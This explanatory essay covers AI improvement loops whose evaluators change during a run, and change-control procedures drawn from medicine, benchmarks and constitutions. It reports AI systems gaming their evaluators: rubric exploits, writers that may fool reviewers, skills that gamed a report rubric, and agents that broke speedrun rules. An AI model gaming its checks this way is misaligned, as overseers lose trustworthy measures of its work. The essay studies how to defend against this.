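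That reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to the winning programmer. The system replaced the reviewer three times before producing the winner, but every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The last reviewer, which arrived after the winner, accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also just 35% of passing ones. Iacob and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that work on the programmer or the reviewer could improve the other, because 83% of the accepted code changes affected code they shared.

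Paper writing provides the best evidence. The intervals are far apart, and the gain remains without the panel member that came from the evolving run itself (about 26% against 42%). But all the reviewers are language models, and they disagree widely, with one accepting 2% of the evolved writer's papers and another 81%. No human expert rated the papers, so the writer may have learned to exploit weaknesses that several reviewers share.

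In proof writing, the two methods' error bars overlap. Both scored 3.73 when compared at the most similar amounts of search, and the evolving run reached 4.33 only after about four times as much search. A hand-designed pipeline scored 4.07 and produced more fully correct proofs, 55.0% against 48.3%.

A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of replacing the grader. Iacob and colleagues evolved both the prover and the grader in two runs, but only one run let the search replace its original grader with an evolved one. The best grader agreed with human grades 67.3% of the time in the run with replacement and 65.7% in the run without it. The best provers scored 3.60 and 3.05, respectively. Both differences favour replacement, but the intervals overlap heavily.

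The same structure can also change the tasks between epochs. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The system added tasks with an obstacle after 20 evaluations and tasks with a larger obstacle after 50. The final test was jumping, which was not part of the search. All five runs with the changing tasks produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five runs with the original tasks. The operators set the schedule, and it did not depend on any agent's results, so it is a simple way to renew a test without letting the loop choose the new tasks.

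### Why the old scores have to go

A new evaluator can have almost no effect if the loop keeps its predecessor's verdicts. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 90 of a writer's 100 papers, and a stricter successor accepts 3 of the next 10. If the loop pools the results, the writer still has an acceptance rate of 85% and will probably stay near the top. If the loop erases the old verdicts, the rate is 30%.

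Iacob and colleagues measured this by comparing the ranking of workspaces before and after a replacement. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Without erasure, the correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher. With erasure, it settled well below 1 in all three tasks, although the best family of workspaces usually survived.

This shows that erasure lets a new evaluator change the direction of the search, but it is weaker evidence that the search then finds something better. In a test on paper reviewing, the best reviewer reached 95.0% on the reference with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of about ten points.

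Erasing the old evaluator's scores also can't undo all of its effects, because the archive still consists of workspaces that the search produced using those scores. If a faulty reviewer made the loop neglect a promising line of work for several thousand steps, its successor starts from an archive with little or none of that work.

### Correcting a reviewer's bias

A reviewer that scores better on human-written papers may still judge AI-written ones poorly. The baseline's best reviewer was 88% accurate on the human papers, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The reference contained no AI-written papers, so testing against it could not reveal this difference.

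Iacob and colleagues used the boundary between epochs to add a new objective. When the system replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded later candidates for rejecting them. A candidate's score became

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is the share of good human papers it accepts, p₋ is the share of bad human papers it rejects, and r is the share of the collected AI papers it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything gets 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither is a way to win.

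The resulting reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of the evolved writers' papers and 32% of the human ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the best reviewer from the same run and 88% for the baseline's. Real reviewers had found half of the 100 human test papers acceptable, and judging by these figures, the new reviewer rejected about 19 of those 50.

Equal acceptance rates may also be wrong. The new objective counts every acceptance of an AI-written paper by the old reviewer as a mistake, but nobody checked whether some of those papers deserved acceptance. The loop's operators judged that AI-written papers were being accepted too easily, and the loop only found a reviewer to fit the objective.

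### Building a metric from ten examples

The Red Queen system needs a large set of reference items, which may not exist for a company's internal reports or database queries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, start with ten. Their method, Double Ratchet, improves an agent's skills along with the metric used to judge them. It builds the metric from small detectors that each look for one particular flaw in an output, so people can inspect what the metric rewards.

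With only ten pass-or-fail labels, a metric that assigns labels at random will match all ten about once in 1,024 attempts, so a search through thousands of metrics would find several that match by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also require the search to respect the consensus among its detectors' verdicts on unlabelled outputs, and they audit the metric against a held-out reference that the search never uses.

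Researchers tested Double Ratchet on writing code, translating questions into database queries, and writing reports. For comparison, they ran the same skill loop with the true answers or, where there were none, the best available rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 88% to 110% of that loop's improvement on held-out tasks. On these tasks, a metric developed from a few examples was almost as useful as a good existing one.

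The fixed reference was essential. When Zhang and colleagues removed the guards that tied the metric to it, the metric collapsed into a detector with no useful content. Removing the rules for adding and retiring detectors did not cause such a collapse.

Even with the guards, the agent developed skills that gamed the rubric for reports. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. A judge that knew the task then preferred the new reports to those from before the run in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. The fix was small, but finding the fault took a judge outside the evolving metric. An operator who adopts this method therefore has to keep running an outside check, even when the metric shows no problem.

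### Attacking a rubric before training on it

Another approach is to search for gaming before the system can learn it. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) applies this to medical writing and advice. A proposer model writes tasks and their rubrics, and a solver model trains on them. Each rubric lists criteria, with points for required content and penalties for errors.

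Before the solver sees a task, an adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. A judge scores both answers, and the rubric passes if the honest one leads by at least 0.20, where 1 is full credit. Nearly 99% of the original rubrics failed this test.

If a rubric fails, the model proposes extra criteria. The loop keeps a positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the exploit doesn't, and a negative criterion only if the reverse is true. In a task about injuries to the joint between the collarbone and the breastbone, the old rubric gave credit for mentioning why a missed displacement matters. Under that rubric, the exploit scored 1.00 and the honest answer 0.47. The repaired rubric required the answer to report that about 30% of backward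 dislocations compress structures in the chest.

The adversary then attacks again. The loop adopts a rewrite only if the new exploit's lead over the honest answer is smaller than before, and it tries at most two rounds of repair. It also uses the exploits to improve the instructions for writing later tasks and rubrics.

Dai and colleagues tested the trained solvers on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 tasks by physicians that was kept outside the training loop. Compared with training on unrepaired tasks and rubrics, the method added 10.9 points for a 9-billion-parameter model and 12.4 for a 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the smaller model's gain, though, came from revising the instructions for tasks and rubrics, which alone raised its score from 42.4 to 50.6. Adding the adversary raised it to 53.3.

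The repairs made the rubrics harder to game but did not make them safe. Across the repaired tasks, the exploit's average lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer reached the required lead of 0.20 in only 22% of cases. In a related check during training, the adversary found a new exploit for 247 of 293 rubrics after their first repair.

After two rounds, every task enters the training pool, even if the adversary can still beat its rubric. Dai and colleagues argue that a stricter rule would discard almost four-fifths of the repaired tasks, each of which is better than its original version. Keeping these tasks is reasonable for a training signal, where the errors in many imperfect rubrics can average out and a fixed benchmark measures the result. A promotion rule needs a stricter standard, because an optimizer that finds just one remaining loophole can get a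 worthless change through.

The method also depends on the honest answer being good. If both answers omit a necessary warning, a criterion about that warning cannot separate them, so the repair step will not keep it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence by having an independent judge confirm that an exploit has a serious defect. Its loop accepts a repair only if the exploit then loses marks and a reviewing agent approves the new criteria.

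Yang and colleagues also tested the rubrics more directly, using pairs of answers for which benchmarks record the better one. Their rubrics were right 77.09% of the time, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method. A version that revised rubrics against ordinary answers, without trying to game them, reached 72.80%. Deliberate attacks therefore seem to improve rubrics, at least on questions where an outside label exists to check them.

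### Criteria that enter and leave service

A loop that keeps adding criteria will eventually have a long list, much of it about faults the system no longer has. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which gives each criterion a life cycle. A language model reads the agent's failed runs and proposes criteria for recurring mistakes. In one series of runs on office tasks, early criteria required the agent to execute the scripts it had written, and later ones required it to check that the right output file existed.

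A judge without access to the run's outcome marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. RuHarness rejects a new criterion if it almost never applies, if no failed run violates it, or if nearly every run violates it. The remaining criteria enter probation.

Most later decisions depend on predictive validity, P. P is the failure rate among runs that violate a criterion minus the failure rate among all runs the criterion applies to. If those rates are 80% and 60%, P is 0.20.

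| Present state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | P is above 0 | Active |
| Probation | No violations for four rounds | Retired |
| Active | Violations in under 5% of runs for three rounds | Dormant |
| Active | The criterion applies less and less often for three rounds | Dormant |
| Active | P is below 0.10 for three rounds | Retired |
| Dormant | Violations in at least 15% of runs | Active |
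| Dormant | No return to active service for four rounds | Retired |

The dormant state is a useful precaution because a fault that disappears after one change to the harness may return after another. RuHarness can then restore the dormant criterion instead of rediscovering it, though it cannot restore a retired one.

In each round, RuHarness uses the ten most informative active criteria to guide its changes to the harness. Across five kinds of task, the resulting agents averaged 53.7% on held-out tests, compared with 44.4% when the initial rubric was frozen and 45.8% with no rubric. Chen, Yan and colleagues conclude that an outdated rubric can do more harm than having none. The 1.4-point difference is too small to establish that, but the frozen rubric clearly helped little, and over time it covered fewer and fewer of the agent's failures.

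RuHarness has a fixed promotion rule, so these results do not support letting an evaluator revise that rule. It chooses among candidates by their success on a separate validation set and promotes the best only if it beats the current harness by more than five percentage points. The changing criteria affect which repairs the optimizer tries. An operator who wants frozen tests could therefore use this life cycle for diagnosis and keep the promotion test unchanged.

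That gate is still fairly weak, because the validation set for software engineering has only 26 tasks and a lead of two is enough to pass. A bad criterion would mostly waste search effort, but a lucky validation result could still cause a false promotion.

### Doing without outside feedback

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest by removing labelled examples and benchmark scores from the loop. The method works on one task at a time. An actor carries out the task, an evaluator checks the result, and the loop can revise the instructions and procedures of both. The task's requirements, the models' weights and the acceptance rules stay fixed.

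The evaluator inspects the actor's work itself rather than relying on the actor's account of it. If the task is to prepare a budget, for example, the evaluator can open the workbook, read the cells and recompute the totals. When it finds a mistake, an editing model can write a new instruction for the actor in response, a new check for the evaluator, or both.

The method tests a revised evaluator by having the old and new versions inspect the same outputs. A fixed reviewer compares their reports and judges which one has better evidence and uses the relevant criteria. It makes the comparison twice, with the reports in opposite orders, because language models may favour whichever comes first. The new evaluator replaces the old one only if it wins both times.

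The current evaluator helps select the best output, which may come from an earlier round. The method adopts a revised actor only if that actor just produced the selected output and the output clearly wins its comparisons. A better evaluator can therefore help recover a good earlier output without crediting the new actor for it.

On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office workflow tasks, the method passed 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points over three runs. An adapted Red Queen system passed 33.7%, but to make the comparison Lin and colleagues had to remove its labelled reference, which removed the main safeguard of the original design. A search that could use the benchmark's real scores passed 42.6%, so outside feedback still added 5.6 points.

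The new method also had the highest score among those without outside feedback on banking conversations (49.5% against 45.4%) and professional documents (82.4% against 80.1%). Only part of these gains comes from revising the evaluator. When Lin and colleagues froze the evaluator but let it keep inspecting the outputs, the AutomationBench score fell by 1.6 points. When they let it evolve but not make new inspections, the score fell by 2.7. Both changes also lowered the average on the other two sets, but most of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

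A more direct test of the evaluators used six saved outputs for each task. The final evaluators selected a passing output more often than the initial one, raising the pass rate by 4.6 points. Since the outputs were the same, this improvement must have come from better selection. So an evaluator can improve without labels, at least if the task leaves files or records that the evaluator can inspect.

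The method was less reliable at deciding which actor changes to keep. Although it rejected 89.3% of the changes that made the output worse, compared with 71.2% for the adapted Red Queen system, 22.4% of the changes it adopted that had a measurable effect made the output worse. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and selected a failing output.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the actor, the evaluator and the reviewer may misread evidence in the same way. In their experiments, such an error could do only limited damage, because the method ran for three rounds and discarded its revised procedures after each task. In a loop that keeps its evaluators for hundreds of rounds, a shared error could become part of every later check, and without outside labels the loop might never detect it.

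## The case for revision by people under written change control

If an actor, its evaluator and the reviewer that compares them all misread the evidence in the same way, the correction has to come from outside the loop. Supporters of change control want people to make it. They think that a test reflects a decision about what counts as better, and that someone who answers for the consequences should make that decision. They care about who may change a test, on what evidence and with what record. They don't object to changing tests during a run, or to programs that find faults and suggest repairs. Medicine and software engineering have had to settle the same questions, so there are established procedures to borrow.

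### The parts of a change procedure

Change control starts from a baseline, which is a numbered version of the whole test that everyone agrees is in force. For an improvement loop, the baseline includes the scoring code, the tasks, the reference examples and the promotion rule, because a change to any of them can move the scores.

The reversed score for sorting networks in the Infinity Machine illustrates the other parts of change control. If someone had noticed the fault during the run, they would have filed a written request stating that the score rises with the number of comparisons. The published scores fit the formula (c − 175)/11, where c is the number of comparisons. The request would have proposed (186 − c)/11 instead, which gives 0 to a network with 186 comparisons, 0.545 to the record of 180 and 0.636 to a network with 179.

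An impact assessment then lists whatever depended on the old version, such as the candidates that the loop kept or dropped because of it. Someone other than the requester approves or refuses the change. The approver needs to be someone who hasn't already made the same mistake and has nothing to gain from the new scores, but doesn't need to be a better engineer than the requester.

The next step is to test the change itself. In this case, it would be enough to score a few networks of known quality and check that those with fewer comparisons score higher. This check takes little effort and would have caught the fault. Finally, the operator logs the change and keeps the old test, along with the system that was current under it, so that they can reverse the change.

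### Routine, normal and emergency changes

Putting every change through all these steps would be slow, and most of the effort would go into trivial cases. ITIL, a widely used framework for managing computer services, therefore sorts changes into three classes. Standard changes are low-risk and well understood, so people approve the whole class once, in advance. People assess and approve each normal change individually. Emergency changes can't wait for the full procedure, so a smaller group approves them quickly.

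An emergency change needs a review afterwards because the people who made it skipped the steps that catch mistakes. They were in a hurry and may have fixed a symptom rather than the cause. Without a later review, temporary fixes also tend to become permanent, and anyone who finds the normal procedure tiresome has a reason to call their change an emergency.

In an improvement loop, the best emergency measure is usually to stop promoting candidates, because that can't raise any candidate's score. The Infinity Machine does something like this when it holds an edit after an unusually large jump in the score. People can safely let a program stop promotions without letting it rewrite the test.

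### Medical devices: approving changes before they exist

The closest official precedent for an improvement loop comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer that retrains the AI model in a medical device may have to apply for authorization again each time. Since December 2022, US law has also allowed manufacturers to use a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer's original application describes the planned changes and the tests they must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

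The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a December 2024 version in August 2025. The first of a plan's three parts describes each change, the second sets out how the manufacturer will make and check it, and the third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The FDA's December 2024 text describes several hypothetical devices. One is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan allows the change if false alarms fall significantly and the model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

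Comparing each update with the original device catches small losses that add up. Suppose the margin allows sensitivity to fall by two percentage points, and each update lowers it by one. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could pass while sensitivity fell by ten points. Compared with the original, the third update would fail. The FDA asks for tests against both the original and the latest version. The Infinity Machine's gate compares a candidate only with the current system and lets each group's average score fall by up to 0.03, so in principle ten promotions could lower a group's average by 0.30.

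The plan also has to state what happens when a change misses its criteria. The FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and leave that change out of the device, unless an analysis finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan, in which case the manufacturer may run the test again. This exception is sensible when a file was corrupted, but a manufacturer could also use it to retry until a change passes. A worthless change with a 5% chance of passing a test has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. An operator who copies this exception should require a written explanation of the cause before the second attempt.

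Other parts of the guidance deal with problems that improvement loops also have. Manufacturers have to keep test data away from the people developing the model. If they plan to reuse test data, the FDA asks how they will avoid learning too much about it from the results. It lets them choose the method, which could be a procedure such as REUSE. The agency also asks whether they have a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

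### What a device plan does to the test

Through these plans, the FDA mainly approves changes to the product in advance. It is much stricter about changes to the test, as another of its examples shows. A manufacturer has a plan to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients. It collects the new data but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan (the reference standard is the method for establishing the right answer in each case). Although the plan covered the retraining, the manufacturer needs a new application, because it would be judging the change by a standard that the FDA has not reviewed.

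The test data can change more freely. A plan can describe how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results still represent current patients and care. A manufacturer can therefore refresh its test cases under a procedure approved in advance, but it can't change how it decides which answers are correct. That distinction would suit an improvement loop, because drawing new held-out tasks from the same population is mechanical, while altering the labels or the scoring formula changes what the system is selected for.

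Changing the plan itself normally requires a new application too. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer summarize the changes and, where practical, mark them against the authorized text. The letter of authorization names the plan by title and version number, so there should be little dispute about which test was in force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product. An AI developer that breaks its own change procedure usually faces no comparable penalty, so adopting the same paperwork would not give it the same incentive to comply.

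Regulators elsewhere have adopted the same structure. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its final principles, *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, on 6 August 2026. According to the principles, a revised plan will probably need new authorization, though some countries may let manufacturers make minor revisions without it. The forum also wants manufacturers to monitor the cumulative effect of their changes, since changes that are acceptable one at a time may not be acceptable together.

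The IMDRF acknowledges that a plan takes longer to prepare and review, and can delay a product's launch. It suggests that a manufacturer could submit the plan with the first later change to the product instead of with the original product. Similarly, the operator of a loop could review the first few revisions individually, then write standing permissions once it is clear which kinds keep coming up. The forum describes how plans can benefit patients but gives no measurements of those benefits.

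### Clinical trials: changing the analysis while blind

Researchers running a clinical trial often discover that their planned analysis is unsuitable only after they have collected data, a problem that device plans largely avoid. If they could choose a new analysis after seeing which treatment did better, they could choose one that favours the result they want. Suppose a useless drug is tested on five independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and a researcher who picks the outcome afterwards can report that one.

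Since 1998, the main international guideline on trial statistics, ICH E9, has allowed statisticians to review the data after the last observation but before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. During this blind review, statisticians can see missing values, outliers and the overall spread of the results, and they may update the analysis plan in response. They must finalize the plan before unblinding and record the dates of both. Any change they make to the trial's main features as a result of the review requires a formal amendment to the protocol.

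Researchers can still run other analyses after unblinding, but the guideline does not let them present the results as confirmatory. This is a useful compromise between forbidding late changes and treating them like planned analyses, because readers can learn from a late analysis while knowing that the results could have influenced the choice of analysis.

US regulations also allow emergency changes to a clinical trial's protocol. A sponsor normally has to submit a protocol change to the FDA and get an ethics board's approval before making it. If the change removes an apparent immediate hazard to patients, the sponsor may make it at once, but must then notify both bodies and file the amendment. A sponsor can't use this exception to make a disappointing trial look better.

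An improvement loop can't copy a trial's blinding exactly, because a trial usually unblinds its main results once, whereas a loop produces scores in every round and its operator has usually seen them. The approver of a test revision could still work blind. A request can include the faulty task, the disputed outputs and the proposed rule, but omit the candidates' names and the effect on their totals. A program then recomputes the scores only after the approver has decided. If someone found the fault by studying the leading candidate's results, the log should record that, much as a trial report marks an analysis that came after unblinding.

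### Medicare: retiring a measure that everyone passes

Tests also need a procedure for retiring them. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, collects quality measures from hospitals, such as how often they give a recommended treatment. The agency calls a measure "topped-out" when nearly all hospitals reach the top. Such a measure still costs money to collect but no longer separates good hospitals from poor ones.

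Its hospital reporting rules define the term with two conditions, and a measure must meet both. The 75th and 90th percentiles of hospitals must be no more than two standard errors apart. The truncated coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean after removing the highest and lowest 5% of hospitals, must be 0.10 or less.

Suppose the hospital at the 75th percentile scores 98.8% on a measure and the one at the 90th scores 99.6%. If the standard error is 0.5 points, the difference of 0.8 points is within the limit of two standard errors, or 1.0. If the remaining hospitals average 96% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the coefficient of variation is 4/96, or about 0.04, so the measure meets both criteria for being topped-out.

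The agency decides case by case whether to remove a measure that meets the definition, after proposing the removal in public and taking comments. It may keep a measure because hospitals might neglect the treatment once nobody counts it. In 2017 the agency adopted a timetable for its doctors' payment programme under which a measure generally has to be topped out for several years in a row before removal.

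The agency can also remove a hospital measure immediately if its continued use raises a specific safety concern, but it must tell hospitals and the public why. In the late 2000s, it dropped a measure that had rewarded hospitals for giving heart-attack patients a beta blocker soon after arrival, once newer evidence had linked very early treatment to harm in some patients. A hospital could have scored well on that measure while harming patients, so waiting for the next annual revision would have been hard to defend.

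A loop's operator could adopt a numerical trigger like this one but would have to interpret it differently. Medicare compares thousands of separate hospitals, while the candidates in a loop mostly descend from one another and share their strengths and faults. A perfect score may also come from a lenient evaluator. The frozen reviewer in the Red Queen experiment ended up accepting every paper, which would meet any definition of topped-out, but the right response was to examine the reviewer as well as to find harder tasks. The trigger should therefore start a review. If the test is sound but too easy, the operator can stop using it to rank candidates and keep it to check that later versions haven't become worse.

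### MLPerf: new rules between rounds

MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a similar procedure for AI benchmarks. Its MLPerf tests measure how fast computer systems train and run standard models. Companies submit results in rounds, and the tests change between rounds.

In the rules as they stood in May 2024, MLPerf sets out a timetable that starts 28 weeks before the submission deadline.

| Weeks before submission | Step |
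|---|---|
| 28 | Each working group decides how many benchmarks it can handle |
| 26 | The groups choose subject areas to add or remove |
| 24 | Task forces draft benchmarks, and an advisory board forms |
| 20 | The advisory board approves the benchmark, and the model is frozen |
| 16 | "Benchmark code complete. Only bug fixes allowed beyond this point." |
| 4 | "No more bug fixes. Benchmark code now final." |

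The permitted changes become smaller as the deadline approaches. A group can drop a whole subject area six months ahead, but it can't fix a bug a month ahead. This gives companies a stable target, but a fault found in the last four weeks normally has to stay. The groups have to complete every step, but they may vary the dates. For example, the group responsible for running trained models freezes its models and code later than the table shows. A working group can add at most two benchmarks per round.

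The content of the tests has changed substantially under this system. In June 2025, version 5.0 of the training suite replaced a benchmark based on GPT-3 with one based on Llama 3.1 405B, a larger and more recent language model. insideHPC (2025) reported that the task force chose the new benchmark because it represented the current state of the art, and that it immediately attracted more submissions than the old one had in previous rounds. MLCommons (2026) announced the results of version 6.0, which added two more benchmarks, on 16 June 2026. If that round kept to the standard timetable, work on those benchmarks began around early November 2025.

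Disputes during an MLPerf round go to a review committee. The committee tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus", and if it can't, each submitting company gets one vote. Companies may vote on matters that affect their own results, which MLPerf defends on the ground that their competitors are on the committee too. The committee can excuse a company from correcting a fault that changes performance by less than 2%, provided the company corrects it in later submissions.

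The submitters can also depart from the rules altogether by a two-thirds vote, for instance if the schedule turns out to be unworkable. As a safeguard, "Review committee decisions do not create precedents", so an exception lasts for one round unless people deliberately add it to the written rules through the normal process. The weakness is that outsiders can read the new rule but often can't see the case that prompted it, because the committee's deliberations and specific decisions are confidential and the private submission repository is deleted once the next relevant round is public or discontinued.

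### The NanoGPT speedrun: changing a rule during the race

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public race to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It has no rounds and much less procedure. The first record, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. Participants build on each other's published code, so each record becomes the starting point for the next, as in an improvement loop.

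A March 2025 copy of the project's page, *modded nanogpt*, listed three rules for new records. A new record must leave the training and validation data pipelines unchanged. Its average validation loss, which measures prediction error, must be 3.28 or less, with enough runs to show this at a significance level of p < 0.01. It also must not use "any extra torch._inductor.config or torch.compile flags", which are settings for the software that translates the model's code into chip instructions.

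The third rule was added during the race, after the 21st record. According to the page, these settings can save a few seconds of training but can make the translation step take over half an hour. Training took about three minutes at the time, so a few seconds amounted to one or two per cent. The half hour evidently didn't count towards the recorded time, so participants had an incentive to accept the delay. On 1 February 2025, the maintainers timed the 21st record again under the updated rules and entered the result as "not a new record, just re-timing".

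The maintainers handled this small revision well, even though they had no procedure written beforehand for such changes. They gave a reason that holds no matter who has the record, dated the change, and applied the new rule to the existing record, so the next participant didn't have to beat a time that the rules no longer allowed. In a hobby project with open code, public scrutiny can partly replace a written procedure. An automated loop needs the procedure more because it has no rivals watching it.

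Progress on the speedrun continued after the rule changed. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*.

### Whether people are too slow

Under change control, people have to approve changes to the test, but not every candidate system. The objection that no committee can meet as often as a loop runs, which may be thousands of rounds, partly confuses changes to the system with changes to the test. AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, or about one every two hours, but its promotion rule stayed the same throughout. The Red Queen system does replace evaluators, but only at its checkpoints. With doubling intervals, a run of 12,288 evaluations has at most 14 checkpoints, even if the first comes after a single evaluation, so a person could review the proposed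 replacements.

Some methods change their criteria too often for people to approve each change. Dai and colleagues repaired hundreds of rubrics, and RuHarness reconsiders its criteria in every round. For such methods, people can approve classes of change in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. People set the limits and conditions once, a program checks each change against them, and any change outside the limits waits for a person to review it. In an improvement loop, this division of work could look like this.

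| Change | Conditions set in advance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Draw new held-out tasks from the same population | Random draw that the optimizer can't influence, with a fixed sample size and error budget | A program |
| Raise the best known result for a task | A checked solution from a public source | A program |
| Add a criterion used only to suggest repairs | No effect on the promotion rule | A program, with people checking a sample |
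| Retire a test that everyone passes | Threshold met in several epochs, and a replacement ready | A person, after a review |
| Change a label, scoring formula or promotion rule | None | A person other than the requester |
| Stop promotions | Any suspected fault | A program or a person, with a person reviewing before restart |

Under these conditions, the Infinity Machine could have updated its record for error-correcting codes without waiting for anyone. A person would have reviewed the scoring formula for sorting networks. That reviewer might also have missed the reversed range, but would have had a specific formula to check.

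An experiment with AI agents in the speedrun gives a rough idea of how much supervision people may have to provide. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two agents work on the speedrun and intervened about 100 times in total. Most interventions were only to check what an agent was doing, and the company later gave that job to a monitoring agent. But people also had to step in when the agents broke the speedrun's rules, even though it has only a few short ones.

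Waiting is also less disruptive than it first appears, because the loop can keep proposing and testing candidates on the undisputed parts of the test and hold back promotions that depend on the disputed part. But if the fault affects the main score, the operator has to pause until someone decides, and a competitor with looser rules may get ahead in the meantime.

### What a plan cannot foresee

A plan written in advance covers only the changes its authors imagined. In the FDA's example of the hospital alarm, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned and finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer can't advertise the new ability without another application. This problem is likely to come up more often in an improvement loop, since the loop's purpose is to find changes nobody thought of.

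New kinds of gaming are harder still to plan for, because change control can set the procedure for deciding on a fix but not the fix itself. Ganesan had to rewrite the TESS referee four times as new problems came to light. A plan could have specified in advance who may tighten the referee and which catalogues to score again, but not the physical limits that the later versions used, because nobody yet knew which glitches the agents would find.

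Conditions set in advance can also become wrong even while every change still meets them. For example, a random draw from last year's tasks still meets a condition that requires one, even after users have moved on to different work. Several permitted changes may also together produce a test that no one would have approved as a whole, which is why the IMDRF asks for monitoring of cumulative changes. Standing permissions should therefore expire after a set period or number of uses unless someone compares the current test with the original baseline and renews them.

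A broader plan needs fewer interruptions, but it gives the program more room to make changes that no person has considered. Both the FDA and the IMDRF favour plans with a limited number of specific changes, and the FDA wants each change to be testable. This keeps the plans reviewable, but it also means that people will still have to handle the least expected faults, often the most serious, at short notice.

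## The case for making some rules harder to change than others

A change procedure protects a test only while the procedure stays in place. Suppose a company requires someone other than the requester to approve any change to a scoring formula, but keeps that rule in a file any engineer can edit. An engineer who wants a new formula can delete the rule on Monday and approve the formula alone on Tuesday. Neither step breaks a rule in force at the time.

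The remedy is *entrenchment*, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Its supporters accept that tests have to change, and they can leave most revisions to ordinary change control. They want to entrench the rules on who may revise a test and how.

The case for making some rules harder to change is stronger in an improvement loop, because an optimizer searches for anything that raises the score. If it can request revisions to the approval rule, and weakening that rule is easier than improving the system, a long search will probably find a way to weaken it. Operators may also be tempted, because halfway through a run they know which candidate a revision would help, and those who are behind schedule have a reason to find the rule too strict. When they settle the rule before the run, nobody knows yet who will gain from it.

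### How constitutions raise the barrier

Many constitutions require a supermajority for amendments. In the United States, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states have to ratify it. In an improvement loop, reviewers would vote, and they may be people or models. Suppose five reviewers consider a revision, and each independently has an 80% chance of judging it correctly.

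| Approvals required | Chance that a bad revision passes | Chance that a good revision passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring more reviewers to approve a revision keeps out bad revisions, but it also blocks many good ones. It helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If they are five copies of one model with identical blind spots, a bad revision passes 20% of the time no matter how many approvals are required.

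Sweden uses delay to make its constitution harder to change. Under the 1974 Instrument of Government, parliament must pass an amendment twice in identical words, by an ordinary majority each time, with a general election between the votes. The election gives the public a chance to object and may change who casts the second vote. A loop's operator could require two approvals in different epochs from different reviewers, since a second vote by the same reviewers on the same evidence would add little.

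South Africa's constitution sorts its provisions into tiers, some harder to amend than others. The table below lists the majority Section 74 requires for each tier, and the last column has suggestions for what might belong at that tier in an automated AI improvement loop.

| Provision | National Assembly | Provinces | Possible equivalent in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding values, and the subsection that protects them | 75% | Six of nine | Who may revise the tests, and how people can stop the loop |
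| Bill of Rights | Two-thirds | Six of nine | Safety conditions |
| Other constitutional provisions | Two-thirds | Six of nine if the change affects the provinces | Promotion rule |
| Ordinary law | Simple majority | Depends on the subject | New tasks from the same population |

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, contains rules that no parliamentary majority can change. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, their part in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. But under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. An automated improvement loop can likewise have a rule that nobody may change during a run and that lapses when the operator ends the run.

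### Hiding who will benefit

A high barrier doesn't stop decision-makers from serving themselves if enough of them share an interest. Members of Congress, for instance, all benefit from higher congressional pay, so the 27th Amendment delays any change in their pay until after the next House election.

Voters can already punish members for a pay rise once it becomes public. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, argues that this delay adds a further restraint by removing the immediate gain. Members can't collect the money before the election, and they can't be sure of keeping their seats after it. The amendment is a veil rule, which restrains self-interest by making decision-makers uncertain about who will benefit. The name comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society.

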